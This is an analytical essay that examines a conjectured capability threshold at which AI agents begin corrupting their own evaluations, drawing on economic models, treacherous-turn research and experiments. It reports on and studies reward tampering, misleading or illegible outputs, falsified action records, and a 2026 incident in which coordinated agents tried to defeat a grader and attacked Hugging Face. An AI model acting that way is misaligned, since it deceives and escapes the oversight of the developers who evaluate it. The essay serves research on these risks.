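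Turner's objection that reward need not become a trained model's goal also applies here. *Reward Function Design* adds a reason specific to planning agents, which generally judge a plan by a learned estimate of reward instead of the reward function itself. The estimate may be badly wrong about a plan unlike anything in training, such as replacing the company's tests with a line that always reports success. It could be too low for that plan, which would prevent tampering, or too high for some other harmful plan.

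The fifth premise fails for a system with few possible actions, as Towards AI's *Can Reinforcement Learning Agents Learn to Game The System?* points out, but internet access gives a system many. The sixth doesn't account for the possibility that people have other capable systems helping them.

Even if all six premises hold, whether an agent tampers depends on the size of the incentive. In *The Veto Variable*, Clark (2026) makes a similar argument about agents that resist human override, and concedes that knowing the direction of an incentive without its size isn't enough to predict what an agent will do. If tampering would gain the billing agent two points but carries a 10% risk of losing a hundred, the expected loss is about eight points, so an agent that follows the score will leave the file alone.

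### Breadth and resistance

Wider coverage is a natural remedy for gaming, but it doesn't stop an agent that can write to the scoring file, which can record 100 passes out of 100 as easily as 20 out of 20. It may even make tampering more attractive, because once hidden invoices defeat its special cases, an agent that can't repair the fault can get full marks only by tampering.

Wider coverage can also backfire when the work is hard to judge. Suppose a reviewer has an hour, enough to check 500 lines of code for security. A 500-line repair gets a full check, but if the agent submits 2,000 lines, the reviewer can check only a quarter of them. If the company then asks the reviewer to spend half the hour on clarity, the security check covers only an eighth. Wang and Huang therefore advise developers to prioritize an evaluation's robustness over its breadth when an agent nears the capability threshold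 they conjecture.

Each case needs a different defense. To prevent tampering, the company should keep the tests, the scoring file and the logs where the agent can't write to them. But even a perfectly secure grader would still have to read the 2,000 lines. To keep obscurity from earning points, the company could refuse to score any repair that a reviewer can't check in the time available. Some honest repairs are long, and the company would have to split those into smaller tasks or pay for more hours of review.

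## The proposed capability threshold

Wang and Huang's advice to put robustness before breadth rests on a capability threshold whose existence they conjecture but do not prove.

### One assumption and two conjectures

The argument starts from Assumption C1, which concerns the evaluation's effective coverage, K_eff, and the agent's capability, B. Wang and Huang measure capability by the effort budget, and assume that coverage never rises as capability grows:

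∂K_eff/∂B ≤ 0

Passive degradation requires no strategy. The reasoning is that an evaluation that returns a fixed amount of information captures less of the work as the work becomes more complex.

To allow for strategy, the model lets the agent spend an amount m of its budget B on degrading the evaluation. Coverage falls from K₀ to K₀ − h(m), where h(m) is the coverage this destroys, and the agent spends the remaining B − m on the work.

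Under Conjecture 1, the agent sets m to zero below a critical capability, B*. Above B*, m is positive and coverage falls. At B*, a little more effort is worth the same to the agent in either use.

Wang and Huang also conjecture (Conjecture 2) that if the change is sharp enough, the principal's welfare rises with capability up to B* and may then fall over some range above it. They call this range a capability trap.

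They support Conjecture 1 with a partial argument. They assume that the first bit of effort on any quality is extremely productive, so an agent with a tiny budget has better uses for it than manipulation. As the budget grows, the returns to honest work diminish, while they expect the benefit of manipulation to increase. The net benefit of manipulation therefore starts negative and ends positive, so it must equal zero somewhere in between.

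Wang and Huang acknowledge that the net benefit could cross zero several times. A single threshold requires the net benefit to keep rising, which depends on the agent's payoff and on h. They call C1 "plausible but not undeniable" and say that testing the conjectures will require sufficiently capable systems.

### Whether capable work is harder to check

C1 does not follow from information theory. The data processing inequality, which Wang and Huang cite here, limits what a score can reveal about a piece of work. That limit does not tighten as the agent becomes more skilled, and the inequality does not imply that skilled agents produce more complicated work.

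They may do the opposite. An experienced programmer might fix the billing program's currency fault in ten lines, which are easier to review than a novice's rewrite of several files. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments on large programming projects, models with more general knowledge tended to have smaller gaps between visible and hidden test results.

Mathematics provides a stronger counterexample. If an agent writes a proof in a formal language, a program can check every step, so nobody has to follow the argument to know that it is valid. A more capable agent could find a proof that nobody else could, and the program would check it in the same way. People still have to check that the formal statement means what mathematicians intended, and the program doesn't assess the proof's clarity. Wang and Huang accept that formal verification could in principle cover every dimension, but consider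 this unrealistic for general AI.

C1 is more plausible when agents are given larger tasks as they become more capable. A company that has its coding agent fix one fault this year may ask it to rebuild the whole billing system next year, and the reviewers will probably understand less of the result. But in that case coverage falls because the company chose a larger task.

The conjectures don't require coverage to decline by itself. C1 allows coverage to stay constant until the agent acts to reduce it, and the worked models below assume this.

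### Why degrading the evaluation may never pay

A more serious gap is that the partial argument assumes manipulation benefits the agent. In Wang and Huang's model, a covered dimension has effective weight λr + (1 − λ)w, while an uncovered one has only (1 − λ)w. An agent that makes a dimension impossible to judge therefore loses the reward λr and gains nothing.

The billing agent example can be used to check the threshold. If λ is 0.5, the agent's effective weights are 1 for correctness, 1 for speed and 0.5 for security, which the tests don't measure. With the production function 2√e, the agent's best payoff is 2√B times the square root of the sum of the squared weights, or 3√B. If the agent prevents the tests from measuring speed, the weights become 1, 0.5 and 0.5, and its payoff falls to about 2.45√B. The agent loses even if the manipulation takes no effort, and a larger budget increases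 the loss.

The same holds for any number of dimensions and any production function in the model. Lowering some weights while leaving the others unchanged can't raise the best payoff, and the effort spent on lowering them also reduces the budget. So if every dimension that remains covered keeps its own reward weight, m is zero at every level of capability and B* doesn't exist. Conjecture 1 needs a further assumption about what happens to the reward when coverage falls.

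### A model with a threshold

One such assumption is that the total reward weight stays constant, which Wang and Huang's claim about tools also depends on. For example, a reviewer might always give code a mark out of ten. If the code is too tangled for the reviewer to judge its security, the ten points depend on the qualities the reviewer can still judge, and each of those counts for more. The agent can then concentrate its effort on those qualities.

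To complete the model, let the principal value a large number of dimensions equally. The evaluation covers a share k of them, and its total reward weight equals the total true weight, so each covered dimension has 1/k times its true weight. Production is again 2√e. If we scale value so that the first best is 2√B, the agent's payoff is

2√((B − m)(1 + λ²(1/k − 1)))

The first bracket is the effort left for the work. The second grows as coverage shrinks and the points become more concentrated. Now let effort on manipulation reduce coverage from k₀ to

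k = k₀/(1 + cm)

where c measures how easily the agent can obscure its work. The second bracket becomes 1 − λ² + λ²(1 + cm)/k₀. Each unit of m takes one unit from the first bracket and adds λ²c/k₀ to the second. Starting from m = 0, manipulation therefore pays if Bλ²c/k₀ is greater than 1 + λ²(1/k₀ − 1). Solving for B gives the threshold:

B* = (λ² + k₀(1 − λ²)) / (λ²c)

When the budget B is above the threshold B*, the best m is (B − B*)/2, so the agent splits each additional unit of budget equally between the work and obscuring it. With λ = 0.9, k₀ = 0.5 and c = 0.1, B* is about 11.2.

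| Budget | Effort on manipulation | Coverage | True quality | True quality if the agent left the measure alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 50% | 4.7 | 4.7 |
| 20 | 4.4 | 35% | 5.0 | 6.6 |
| 50 | 19.4 | 17% | 5.0 | 10.5 |
| 100 | 44.4 | 9% | 5.0 | 14.9 |

In this model, true quality stays at 2√(k₀/(λ²c)), or about 5.0, however far the agent's capability rises beyond the threshold B*. A more capable agent does more work but directs all of it less well toward true quality, and the two effects cancel exactly, so the principal neither gains nor loses. At a budget of 100, an agent that left the measure alone would be worth three times as much.

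The formula also gives some support to the advice about robustness. Doubling coverage from 50% to 100% raises the threshold only from 11.2 to 12.3, while making the work half as easy to obscure doubles it to 22.3. Beyond the threshold, however, either change raises the level at which quality settles from 5.0 to 7.0. Reducing λ raises the threshold much more than either change, to 25 at λ = 0.5 and 505 at λ = 0.1.

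Capability here means only a larger budget. Real agents also become more skilled, which may make them better at obscuring their work. If c rises from 0.1 to 0.2, the threshold falls to 5.6, so an agent could cross it without a larger budget.

### What produces a trap

The flat line depends on how quickly manipulation reduces coverage. If coverage is k₀/√(1 + cm), which falls more slowly, the threshold is 22.3 and true quality keeps rising beyond it, from 7.0 to 9.6 at a budget of 100. If coverage is k₀/(1 + cm)², which falls faster, the threshold is 5.6 and true quality drops from 3.5 to 1.3 as the budget grows.

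A trap can also come from a fixed cost. In a simpler model, all effort on the work is useful, and the agent's score is 2√(effort on the work). The agent can add 1 point by spending a lump sum of 5 on corrupting the measure. The extra point might be the full marks for security that a reviewer gives after finding no fault in code too tangled to check. (Wang and Huang's model has no such default credit, since a quality that nobody can judge earns nothing.)

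The agent is indifferent between the two plans when

2√B = 2√(B − 5) + 1

So √B and √(B − 5) differ by 0.5. Their squares differ by 5, so their sum must be 10. Therefore √B is 5.25 and B is about 27.6. At that point, the agent withdraws 5 units from the work all at once, and true quality falls from 10.5 to 9.5. It returns to 10.5 when the budget reaches 32.6, which leaves as much for the work as before after the 5 units are taken out.

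The score rises smoothly as the budget crosses the threshold, because both plans score 10.5 there, so it doesn't reflect the drop in true quality. A developer who moved directly from a budget of 25 to one of 40 would not see a drop in quality either, because quality would rise from 10.0 to 11.8. A new generation of a model can therefore improve steadily on the previous one even if it has begun to corrupt its evaluation.

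Raising the lump sum required for corruption has a large effect in this model. If the lump sum is 10 instead of 5, the agent doesn't start corrupting the measure until its budget is about 105. Quality still drops by 1 point, because the drop always equals the bonus, but it now drops from 20.5 instead of 10.5.

Quality can fall through passive degradation as well as manipulation, so a fall would not prove that an agent was manipulating anything. Suppose the total reward weight is constant, λ is 0.9, and doubling the budget from 10 to 20 also makes the work so complex that coverage drops from 50% to 12.5%. True quality then falls from 4.7 to 3.5, although the agent puts no effort into obscuring its work. To tell the two causes apart, researchers would have to measure what the agent puts its effort into as well as what it delivers.

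### Sudden shifts under a fixed measure

The term "phase transition" fits the lump-sum model, where the agent's behaviour jumps at the threshold, but it is misleading for the model with gradual manipulation. In that model, an agent with one unit of budget above the threshold devotes only 4% of its effort to obscuring its work. The slope of the true-quality curve changes at the threshold, but nothing jumps, and a developer might take a long time to notice the change.

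Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, use the term for something they observed in simulations. They trained agents to control traffic, set social-distancing rules in an epidemic, give insulin to a diabetic patient and play an Atari game. They wrote nine faulty proxies for these environments, then increased the size of the agents' neural networks by factors of 100 to 10,000. True reward fell with five of the proxies, and with four of those it fell suddenly at a certain size as the agent switched to a different kind of behaviour.

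In one traffic simulation, the true aim was a short average commute and the proxy was a high average speed. Cars had to join a motorway from a slip road. Smaller neural networks let the cars they controlled merge, which slowed the other traffic slightly. Larger ones stopped those cars on the slip road. The many cars on the motorway then kept moving fast, so average speed rose, but the stopped cars never finished their journeys.

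Other kinds of capability mattered besides size. Pan and colleagues varied how finely a traffic agent could control acceleration, by rounding its choices to coarser or finer steps. With finer control, the proxy reward stayed about the same and the true reward fell. Better information had a similar but weaker effect in the epidemic simulation, where more testing slightly lowered the true reward.

Some of the five cases depend on what the experimenters counted as true reward. In the diabetes simulation, the larger networks did reduce the patient's health risk, which was the proxy. True reward fell because Pan and colleagues defined it from the viewpoint of a patient who wanted the lowest expected cost, and the larger networks used more insulin. In a version of the Atari game that rewarded survival without shooting, bigger networks generally did better on the true score too.

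In all these results, no agent could change the proxy or make its behaviour harder to measure, so even the sudden shifts belong to the Goodhart regime. These shifts count against the part of Conjecture 2 that says welfare rises with capability everywhere below B*. Welfare does rise in Wang and Huang's model, where extra budget adds to every quality, but extra capability doesn't improve every quality in motorway traffic. A sharp fall in true quality is therefore poor evidence that an agent has crossed into the Campbell regime.

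The two kinds of shift might look different to an observer, because the proxy reward rose rapidly at the sudden shifts in the simulations, whereas the score is smooth in the lump-sum model. Pan and colleagues also tried to detect bad behaviour without access to the true reward, by comparing an agent's actions with those of a trusted smaller agent. Each type of detector did little better than chance, or worse, on at least one task. An agent that was also trying to be hard to judge would presumably be harder to detect.

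### What economists know about falsified results

Company managers can falsify the results that determine their pay. Economists have studied the best contract for such cases since the 1980s, but Wang and Huang do not draw on that work. In the multitask models they use, an agent can neglect what nobody measures but cannot interfere with the measurement.

*Optimal Contracts under Costly State Falsification* (Lacker and Weinberg, 1989) models a contract between a party with an uncertain income and another who can insure it. Both see the resulting income, but the first party can falsify it at a cost. For a broad class of costs, the best contract that prevents falsification pays a constant amount over the worst outcomes. For better outcomes, the payment rises by less than a dollar for each extra dollar of income, which limits the gain from falsification. Lacker and Weinberg also find that the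 best contract overall may permit some falsification.

Crocker and Slemrod (2006), in *The Economics of Earnings Manipulation and Managerial Compensation*, add effort to the problem. A manager decides how hard to work, then privately learns the firm's profit and reports a figure that may be inflated. Exaggerating by an amount e costs the manager g(e), which includes the trouble of hiding it and the risk of penalties. They assume g′(0) is zero, so a tiny exaggeration costs almost nothing, and that each further increase costs more than the last.

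Under these assumptions, there is no threshold. The manager exaggerates until the cost of going a little further equals the bonus it would bring. If g(e) is e²/2 and the bonus is 10 cents for each reported dollar, the manager inflates the report by 0.1 units. Halving the bonus halves the exaggeration, but only removing the bonus ends it, and then the manager has less reason to work. Crocker and Slemrod conclude that shareholders who pay for reported earnings have to tolerate some manipulation. The exception is a manager who owns the whole firm and needs no bonus. In Wang and Huang's terms, that manager has a λ of zero.

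Whether AI agents face a threshold may depend on how much effort this first small step takes. Wang and Huang assume that every unit of effort spent on manipulation is taken from the work. For a coding agent, though, the first step towards obscurity may save effort, because the agent can skip writing comments and tidying tangled code. If the reviewer's confusion also earned points, even a weak agent would take that step, and obscurity would increase gradually from the beginning.

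Different assumptions about the cost of manipulation lead to different results. In *Ex-post moral hazard and manipulation-proof contracts*, Lauzier (2021) considers an entrepreneur who can borrow secretly to make a business look more profitable. If every dollar borrowed costs $1.10 to repay, investors can prevent this by never paying the entrepreneur more than $1.10 for an extra dollar of reported profit. Lauzier proves that the best contract always prevents manipulation when the cost per dollar is constant. If the cost per dollar rises with the amount borrowed, the best contract sometimes allows manipulation, because the stronger incentive produces enough extra effort to outweigh the money wasted on borrowing.

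In all these models, the principal designs the contract knowing that the agent may cheat. Wang and Huang's principal does not respond, so their threshold is the point at which manipulation would begin if nobody adjusted the reward. A principal who anticipated manipulation could weaken the reward first, as far as training allows, so B* depends partly on what the developer chooses.

In Crocker and Slemrod's model, a higher profit always leads to a higher report, so shareholders, who understand the manager's incentives, can infer the true profit from the report. The manipulation still wastes resources, because the contract can only refer to the reported profit. A developer who knew how an agent inflated its score could make a similar correction, unless the agent had destroyed the information needed to do so.

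Policies meant to reduce misrepresentation can lower a firm's value, or even increase the upward bias in what its managers report. Goldman and Slezak (2006) show this in *An equilibrium model of incentive contracts in the presence of information manipulation*, where stock-based pay encourages managers both to work and to divert the firm's resources into misrepresenting its performance. This diversion is similar to Wang and Huang's m.

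Real bonus schemes sometimes resemble the lump-sum model. Crocker and Slemrod describe how the Canadian company Nortel promised executives 20% of a target bonus for one profitable quarter, 40% for two in a row and the last 40% for four in a row. Under such a scheme, a small increase in reported earnings can bring executives a large bonus if it turns a loss into a profit. Nortel paid selected officers more than $50 million after reporting a profit for the first half of 2003, and in April 2004 announced that it would restate its earnings downward.

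Wang and Huang write that nobody has cleanly observed agents degrading their own contracts in human organisations. The word "cleanly" is fair, because some weaker evidence exists. Crocker and Slemrod cite several studies in which firms that paid managers more in stock and options also manipulated their earnings more, though studies of outright accounting fraud had mixed results. These are correlations, and none identifies a level of managerial ability at which manipulation starts.

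### The comparison with a treacherous turn

Wang and Huang present their threshold as the first economic formalisation of the "treacherous turn", an idea from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. *Scheming AIs* (2023) quotes Bostrom's definition, in which a weak AI "behaves cooperatively (increasingly so, as it gets smarter)" but, once strong enough, strikes without warning, takes control and pursues its own final goals.

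In Bostrom's main example, an AI deceives its developers. It works out that they will release it only if it seems friendly, so it behaves well until they can no longer stop it. Danaher explains in *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters* that good behaviour in tests would then no longer show that an AI was safe, however many tests it passed.

The threshold model resembles this in two ways. First, only the agent's capability changes, while its objective stays the same. Second, below B*, the agent does no manipulation, whether its work would be easy or hard to obscure. Developers therefore could not infer c from a weak agent's behaviour, or predict from it how soon a stronger version would cross the threshold.

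The model leaves out most of what defines a treacherous turn. It has only one period, so the agent cannot behave well now to gain an advantage later. Wang and Huang leave a game with several periods to future work. The agent doesn't hide its objective or ability, and the model has no overseer whose beliefs the agent could distort. The change is also reversible, because the principal could still replace the evaluation after the agent degraded it.

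Bostrom also allows for a case that matches the threshold model more closely. An AI told to make its sponsor happy does useful work at first, then becomes capable enough to discover that electrodes in the sponsor's brain would satisfy the goal better. *Scheming AIs* notes that Bostrom's definition does not require the early good behaviour to be part of a strategy for gaining power. The model captures this simpler idea that a new option becomes the best one as capability grows. However, the AI in Bostrom's example may conceal its plan until nobody can resist, which the AI in the model never needs to do.

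Stuart Armstrong's 2016 sketch, *a toy model of the treacherous turn*, spells out the missing conditions. A shopkeeper rewards an agent with hearts for bringing crystals, and guards the machine that makes the hearts. The agent finds a bow, which it needs to reach some of the crystals but could also use to kill the shopkeeper. For the agent to turn on the shopkeeper and take the machine, it must be able to do so, know that it can, and want to. The shopkeeper must also be unaware of this, and the agent must know that the shopkeeper is unaware. Wang and Huang's model includes the ability and the motive, but nothing corresponding to the last two conditions.

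Armstrong also describes how concealment could develop without a plan. Suppose rudeness helps agents get crystals from others, but the shopkeeper shuts down any agent that shows signs of it. The agents that survive and do best will then be rude in ways the shopkeeper can't detect. After enough rounds of selection, they become good at hiding things, and can later use the same methods to hide something more dangerous.

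Later experiments tested whether training would produce such a turn. In a computer version of the game, an agent received a perfectly reliable bow halfway through each 200-step round. *Investigating the Treacherous Turn in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ashcraft, Karra and colleagues, 2025) reports that a simple learning method produced an agent that served the shopkeeper for 100 steps and then killed him. But the agent had memorised a fixed sequence of moves, and failed completely if its starting position changed.

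Ashcraft and colleagues then used a neural network, varied the layout and made betrayal worth more than honest work. The network never learned to betray the shopkeeper, because it stopped exploring once it had learned to collect crystals. Networks showed the treacherous turn only when the researchers trained it into them. In one method, they trained a network both with and without the bow, and rewarded only betrayal whenever it had one. In another, they trained a network to imitate a scripted player that betrayed the shopkeeper. When the bow arrived partway through, the first method produced the intended behaviour in 88% of rounds and imitation in 89%. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from the research programme behind the study, likewise records that no treacherous turn arose naturally in the environments explored.

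These were small networks in simple games, and a language model that can reason about its situation might find the better plan without having to find it by chance. Still, the results reveal an assumption in Conjecture 1. B* is the point at which degrading the evaluation would benefit the agent, but whether a trained agent then starts doing it depends on whether training or the agent's own reasoning discovers the option.

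The claim to be first is also doubtful. *Imperfect Recall and AI delegation*, an earlier economics paper, models an AI that may behave well only because it is being tested. The principal hides whether a task is real, which can lead a misaligned AI to reveal itself or to behave well throughout. In *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026), which appeared two months before Wang and Huang's paper, people choose whether to trust an AI or act against it first, and the AI chooses whether to cooperate or fight. If the AI would gain from fighting, or is indifferent, no peaceful equilibrium exists. Neither paper models an AI that shifts its budget from work to manipulation, so that mechanism is still Wang and Huang's own.

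A more recent model includes the beliefs and the concealment. In *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026), people don't know whether an AI is highly capable or whether it is misaligned. A capable AI can pay a cost ζ to appear weak, and an evaluation exposes the pretence with probability η. The AI gains V if people let it continue. When people would stop any AI that they saw was capable, a misaligned one does better by hiding if

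(1 − η)V − ζ > 0

If V is 10 and ζ is 2, hiding is the better choice as long as the evaluation catches fewer than 80% of attempts. An aligned AI has at least as much reason to hide, because it also values the good it could do if people let it continue. People therefore can't tell whether an AI is dangerous from the fact that it hides. In this game, whether an agent misleads its evaluators depends on how they would react to the truth and how often they detect a lie, and Wang and Huang's formula for the threshold includes neither factor.

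## Evidence that agents corrupt their own evaluation

In Wang and Huang's Campbell regime, agents put effort into making their work harder to judge. Two experiments from 2024 come close to showing this in language models. In both, people became worse at checking a model's work after developers had trained it.

### Wrong answers that look right

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained small language models on two tasks. One was to read a long passage, choose between two answers to a question and argue for the choice, and the other was to write a program. People then judged the work on 250 questions from each task, with three minutes for each answer and ten for each program. They earned more for correct verdicts, didn't know whether the work came from before or after training, and could run the programs on their own tests.

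| Task and source of the training reward | Wrong work accepted before training | Wrong work accepted after training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, with a reward model based on judgements of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, with a reward model based on chatbot users' preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, with two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Overall approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, while the share of correct work hardly changed. The judges tried at least as hard as before, using their full three minutes on the answers and spending slightly longer on the programs. When Wen and colleagues trained models on true correctness instead, the models improved at the tasks, and their mistakes misled people far less often. The flaws in the reward therefore seem to have caused the problem.

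On the question-answering task, models earned reward for misleading people, because the reward models predicted what people would approve. The trained models invented more believable evidence and defended wrong answers more consistently. Other people, reading without a time limit, had established the correct answers, so judges with more time would have rejected the wrong answers that hurried judges accepted.

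The programs also became harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, but no reader influenced the reward. The model received the reward for passing the two simplest tests for each problem, which Wen and colleagues chose because people in a pilot study had relied on a few simple tests. The tangled code was therefore a by-product of training, although it had the same effect on the judges as a deliberate strategy would. The judges could not follow the logic, so they relied on their own tests. In one example, the trained model's program passed every test the judge wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. The program the model wrote before training was easier to read and passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests.

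Wen and colleagues also tried a detector that reads a model's internal activity. It did little better than guessing on their model, although a similar detector had worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write faulty code.

The experiment didn't vary capability, so it can't show where a capability threshold lies. But it shows that misleading work doesn't require an advanced agent, since each model had only about seven billion weights. Either the threshold for this behaviour is very low, or there is none, as in Crocker and Slemrod's model of managers, where the first small exaggeration costs almost nothing.

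### Right answers that nobody can follow

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, trained a model from OpenAI's GPT-4 family on school mathematics and rewarded only a correct final answer. The model became much better at the problems, but its solutions grew longer as it solved each problem in several ways. Later in training they became largely unintelligible, even when the answer was right. Contractors who had 45 seconds to check each solution became slower and less accurate, especially on problems the model often got wrong.

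This somewhat supports Wang and Huang's assumption that evaluation covers less as agents improve, but the effect depends on the evaluator. The program that checked the final answers worked as well at the end of training as at the start, and only the human readers became less effective. The model received no reward for confusing them, so this was passive degradation in Wang and Huang's terms.

Kirchner and colleagues also found a remedy. They first trained a small model, the verifier, to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. They then trained a larger model, the prover, by rewarding it for solutions that convinced the verifier. These solutions had to be correct when the prover was in its "helpful" role and wrong when it was in its "sneaky" role. In the next round, they trained a new verifier on these solutions as well, which made it harder to fool.

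By the end of training, contractors could check the helpful prover's solutions as well as they could check solutions from before training, and the prover solved substantially more problems than it had at the start. It still solved fewer than the model trained only on correct answers, a loss that Kirchner and colleagues call a "legibility tax".

The relative size of the two models mattered. The method worked when the verifier's initial training used between a thousandth and about a sixtieth as much computing power as the prover's. Training became unstable with a verifier ten times smaller than that range. With a verifier as large as the prover, the solutions were accurate but hard to read. Kirchner and colleagues can't rule out poor tuning as the cause of these failures, but they suspect that a very weak verifier can't check the work at all, and that a prover can easily predict the mistakes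 of a verifier like itself.

The method treats training as a game in which the verifier moves first and is chosen on the assumption that the prover will exploit it, much as Holmstrom and Milgrom's employer designs a contract knowing how the worker will respond. How hard the work is to judge then depends partly on the developer's choices. However, the experiment covered only school mathematics with known answers, and training the verifier requires correct answers.

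Both experiments used models far weaker than today's and gave judges only minutes or seconds, so the judges' error rates are poor evidence of how well an expert with a full day could check a current agent.

### Tampering under experimental conditions

Research on tampering tests more directly whether a model will alter the scorer or its records when it can. *Reward Hacking and Agent Containment Failure* (Ozer, Erenay and Berber, 2026) summarises three studies. Denison and colleagues (2024) built a series of tasks with growing opportunities to cheat. They observed tampering with the reward in 45 of 32,768 trials, and in seven of those the model tried to hide it. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) found that models that learned to exploit the rewards of coding tasks also misbehaved more broadly. In one test involving safety research, these models attempted sabotage in 12% of cases. Anthropic's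 *Training a misaligned reward seeker* (August 2026) reports large differences between ordinary models and deliberately misaligned ones, but no evidence that the models sought reward beyond the current task.

Denison and colleagues found tampering in about one trial in 730, under conditions designed to encourage it. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, reviewed studies of systems available up to mid-2025 and rated the evidence for reward hacking "weakly plausible". This label describes the quality of the evidence, not the probability of the behaviour. They based the rating on two studies that agreed with each other, but noted that the rates were low and that nobody had confirmed the behaviour under natural conditions.

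More recent work has looked at whether models reason about their grader. OpenAI calls a model reward-seeking if it represents its grader and adjusts its behaviour to what it believes the grader rewards. Checkpoints of several leading models from partway through training reason explicitly about what their grader rewards, without special prompting. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) reports that reward-seeking trended upward over one production training run. It also finds that models trained to reward-hack are substantially more reward-seeking than the same models without that training.

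These results weaken Turner's objection that trained models may not pursue reward, at least for some current models. They also suggest that an agent could reach Wang and Huang's threshold without becoming more capable. In their model with gradual manipulation, a larger alignment gap λ lowers the threshold, so an agent with a budget of 20 would cross it if training raised λ from 0.5 to 0.9.

### Agents that rewrite their own software

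A self-improving agent changes its own harness, tests the new version and keeps the changes that score well. It may be able to change the code that scores and records its results. In *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents*, Wang, Zhang and Shao (2026) examined published records from four such systems and from ScientistOne, an automated research system whose agents can change their workspace. They counted a change as tampering if it broke any of seven conditions, such as the requirement that records match the actual results. In one illustration, a two-line edit replaces the measured accuracy with a perfect score.

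An AI auditor, GPT-5.6 Luna, read each round of changes. To test its reliability, Wang, Zhang and Shao had planted pairs of edits in real records. One edit in each pair broke a condition, and the other did a similar job properly. Luna found 74.9% of the edits that broke a condition and wrongly flagged 6.3% of those that didn't.

| System | Rounds with at least one finding | Average findings remaining in the final best agent |
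|---|---|---|
| ADAS | 84.6% | Unknown |
| HyperAgents | 73.6% | 5.2 |
| DGM | 63.1% | 3.5 |
| ScientistOne | 29.6% | 1.0 |
| AFlow | 18.3% | 0.3 |

Some of these findings are probably false alarms. If a round contained three harmless edits like the planted ones, and Luna had an independent 6.3% chance of flagging each, it would flag 18% of rounds without tampering, about AFlow's rate. Matching HyperAgents' rate would take about 20 such edits per round. The planted edits closely resembled tampering, so ordinary edits probably cause fewer false alarms, which makes the higher rates harder to explain as false alarms.

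The definition is also broad enough to include an honest mistake in a log, because it doesn't depend on intent or on whether the change helped the agent. Nearly half of AFlow's findings concerned records that credited a result to the wrong source. Accidental corruption still needs repair, but it isn't evidence that agents tamper because it benefits them.

More worryingly, some flagged edits that entered HyperAgents and DGM during the first ten rounds were still there after 80 to 100 rounds. Selecting for high scores didn't remove them. It may have favoured them, or they may have come along with useful changes. Researchers could find out by removing the flagged edits from the final agents and scoring both versions with a protected copy of the tests.

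### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark for hacking skills. Each agent had to break into a program through one specified weakness and retrieve a hidden string as proof. OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructs the events of 7 to 13 July. Two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI systems, conducted it with one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. About 95% of the agents were copies of an internal research model and about 5% of GPT-5.6 Sol.

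ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30% to 40% of the target programs can't be exploited through the specified weakness. They included these impossible tasks unintentionally, because it is often hard to tell whether a weakness can be exploited. The agents that started looking for ways to cheat had usually received one of these tasks.

Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct string for any task. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and concluded from it that a scorer would also read their transcripts and fail any agent that hadn't used the specified weakness. OpenAI ran no such check, so an agent could have earned full marks by submitting the string.

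Hundreds of agents spent days working together to get past a check that didn't exist. They tried to replace the target programs with easier ones, falsify the records of their own actions and interfere with the grading. The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this work. An AI analysis of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time found that 97 were interested in the scorer, and that learning about it was the main motive for about 60. METR did not check these classifications in detail.

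At least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts that METR examined, or about 7%, contained false records of what the agent had done. All the cases it found were small tests that were easy to spot. METR found no agent that had falsified its record on a large scale, although it might have missed more skilful falsification. The 7% is a share of transcripts, although Ozer and colleagues describe it as the success rate of attempts at concealment. It also does not represent all the agents in the evaluation, because nearly all the transcripts came from the minority that used the message board.

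When the agents reasoned about false records, they were almost always thinking about the automated scorer. METR found only rare and weak signs that they wanted to deceive people. However, no agent tried to alert a person to what the others were doing, and METR found at most six that considered it. Many recognised that the attack was outside their task. One noted this and then reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

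This was tampering, because the scorer the agents imagined would have reached a different verdict if it had seen an accurate copy of the records. It therefore isn't a clean example of Wang and Huang's Campbell regime.

The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had far more material than they could read. They delegated most of the analysis to copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, and couldn't rule out that it had misled them. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their account, though METR says that any omission important to its conclusions is marked. The investigation did not cover how training had produced the behaviour.

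### When honest work earns nothing

The incident is more consistent with an agent comparing returns than with one reaching a fixed level of capability. In the lump-sum model, an agent starts corrupting the measure at a budget of about 27.6 units, when its last 5 units of honest work earn less than the 1 point it could gain by corruption. If the task is impossible, honest work earns nothing, so the agent should start corrupting the measure as soon as it has 5 units. The threshold falls from about 27.6 to 5 even though the agent hasn't changed. Capability still matters, because an agent that can't find or carry out the corruption can't gain from it.

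Some agents made this kind of comparison explicitly. One prepared a way to interfere with the scorer but removed it minutes before submitting its answer. It was more than 90% confident that the string it already had would be accepted. It estimated that interfering could help in less than 5% of cases and had a more than 10%, perhaps more than 20%, chance of spoiling the result. Another agent still had a very large budget when other agents asked it to end its run early so that they could learn about the scorer. It agreed because it believed that having seen the correct string had already disqualified it: "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational."

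Both ExploitGym agents were partly wrong about how they were scored, whereas Wang and Huang's agent knows what the evaluation covers and rewards. With that knowledge, the ExploitGym agents could have submitted the string and stopped, so their mistaken belief that transcripts would be checked explains much of the effort they spent on tampering. A transcript check is a form of wider coverage, but ironically, merely expecting one made a simple cheat look worthless and tampering look necessary.

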